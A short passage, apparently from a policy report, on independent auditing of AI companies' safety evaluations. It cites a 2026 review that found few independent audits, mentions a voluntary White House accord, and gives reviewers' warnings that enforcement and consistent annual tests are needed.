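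Progress on audits was slow before these laws. In its summer 2026 review, the Institute found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that Google DeepMind had no formal audit at all. The voluntary White House accord of September encourages companies to work with an outside auditor. The Institute's reviewers warned that the new legal duties will help only if governments enforce them rigorously and do not let them become box-ticking exercises. Audit reports will also show whether safety is improving only if auditors apply the same tests to every company and repeat them each year.
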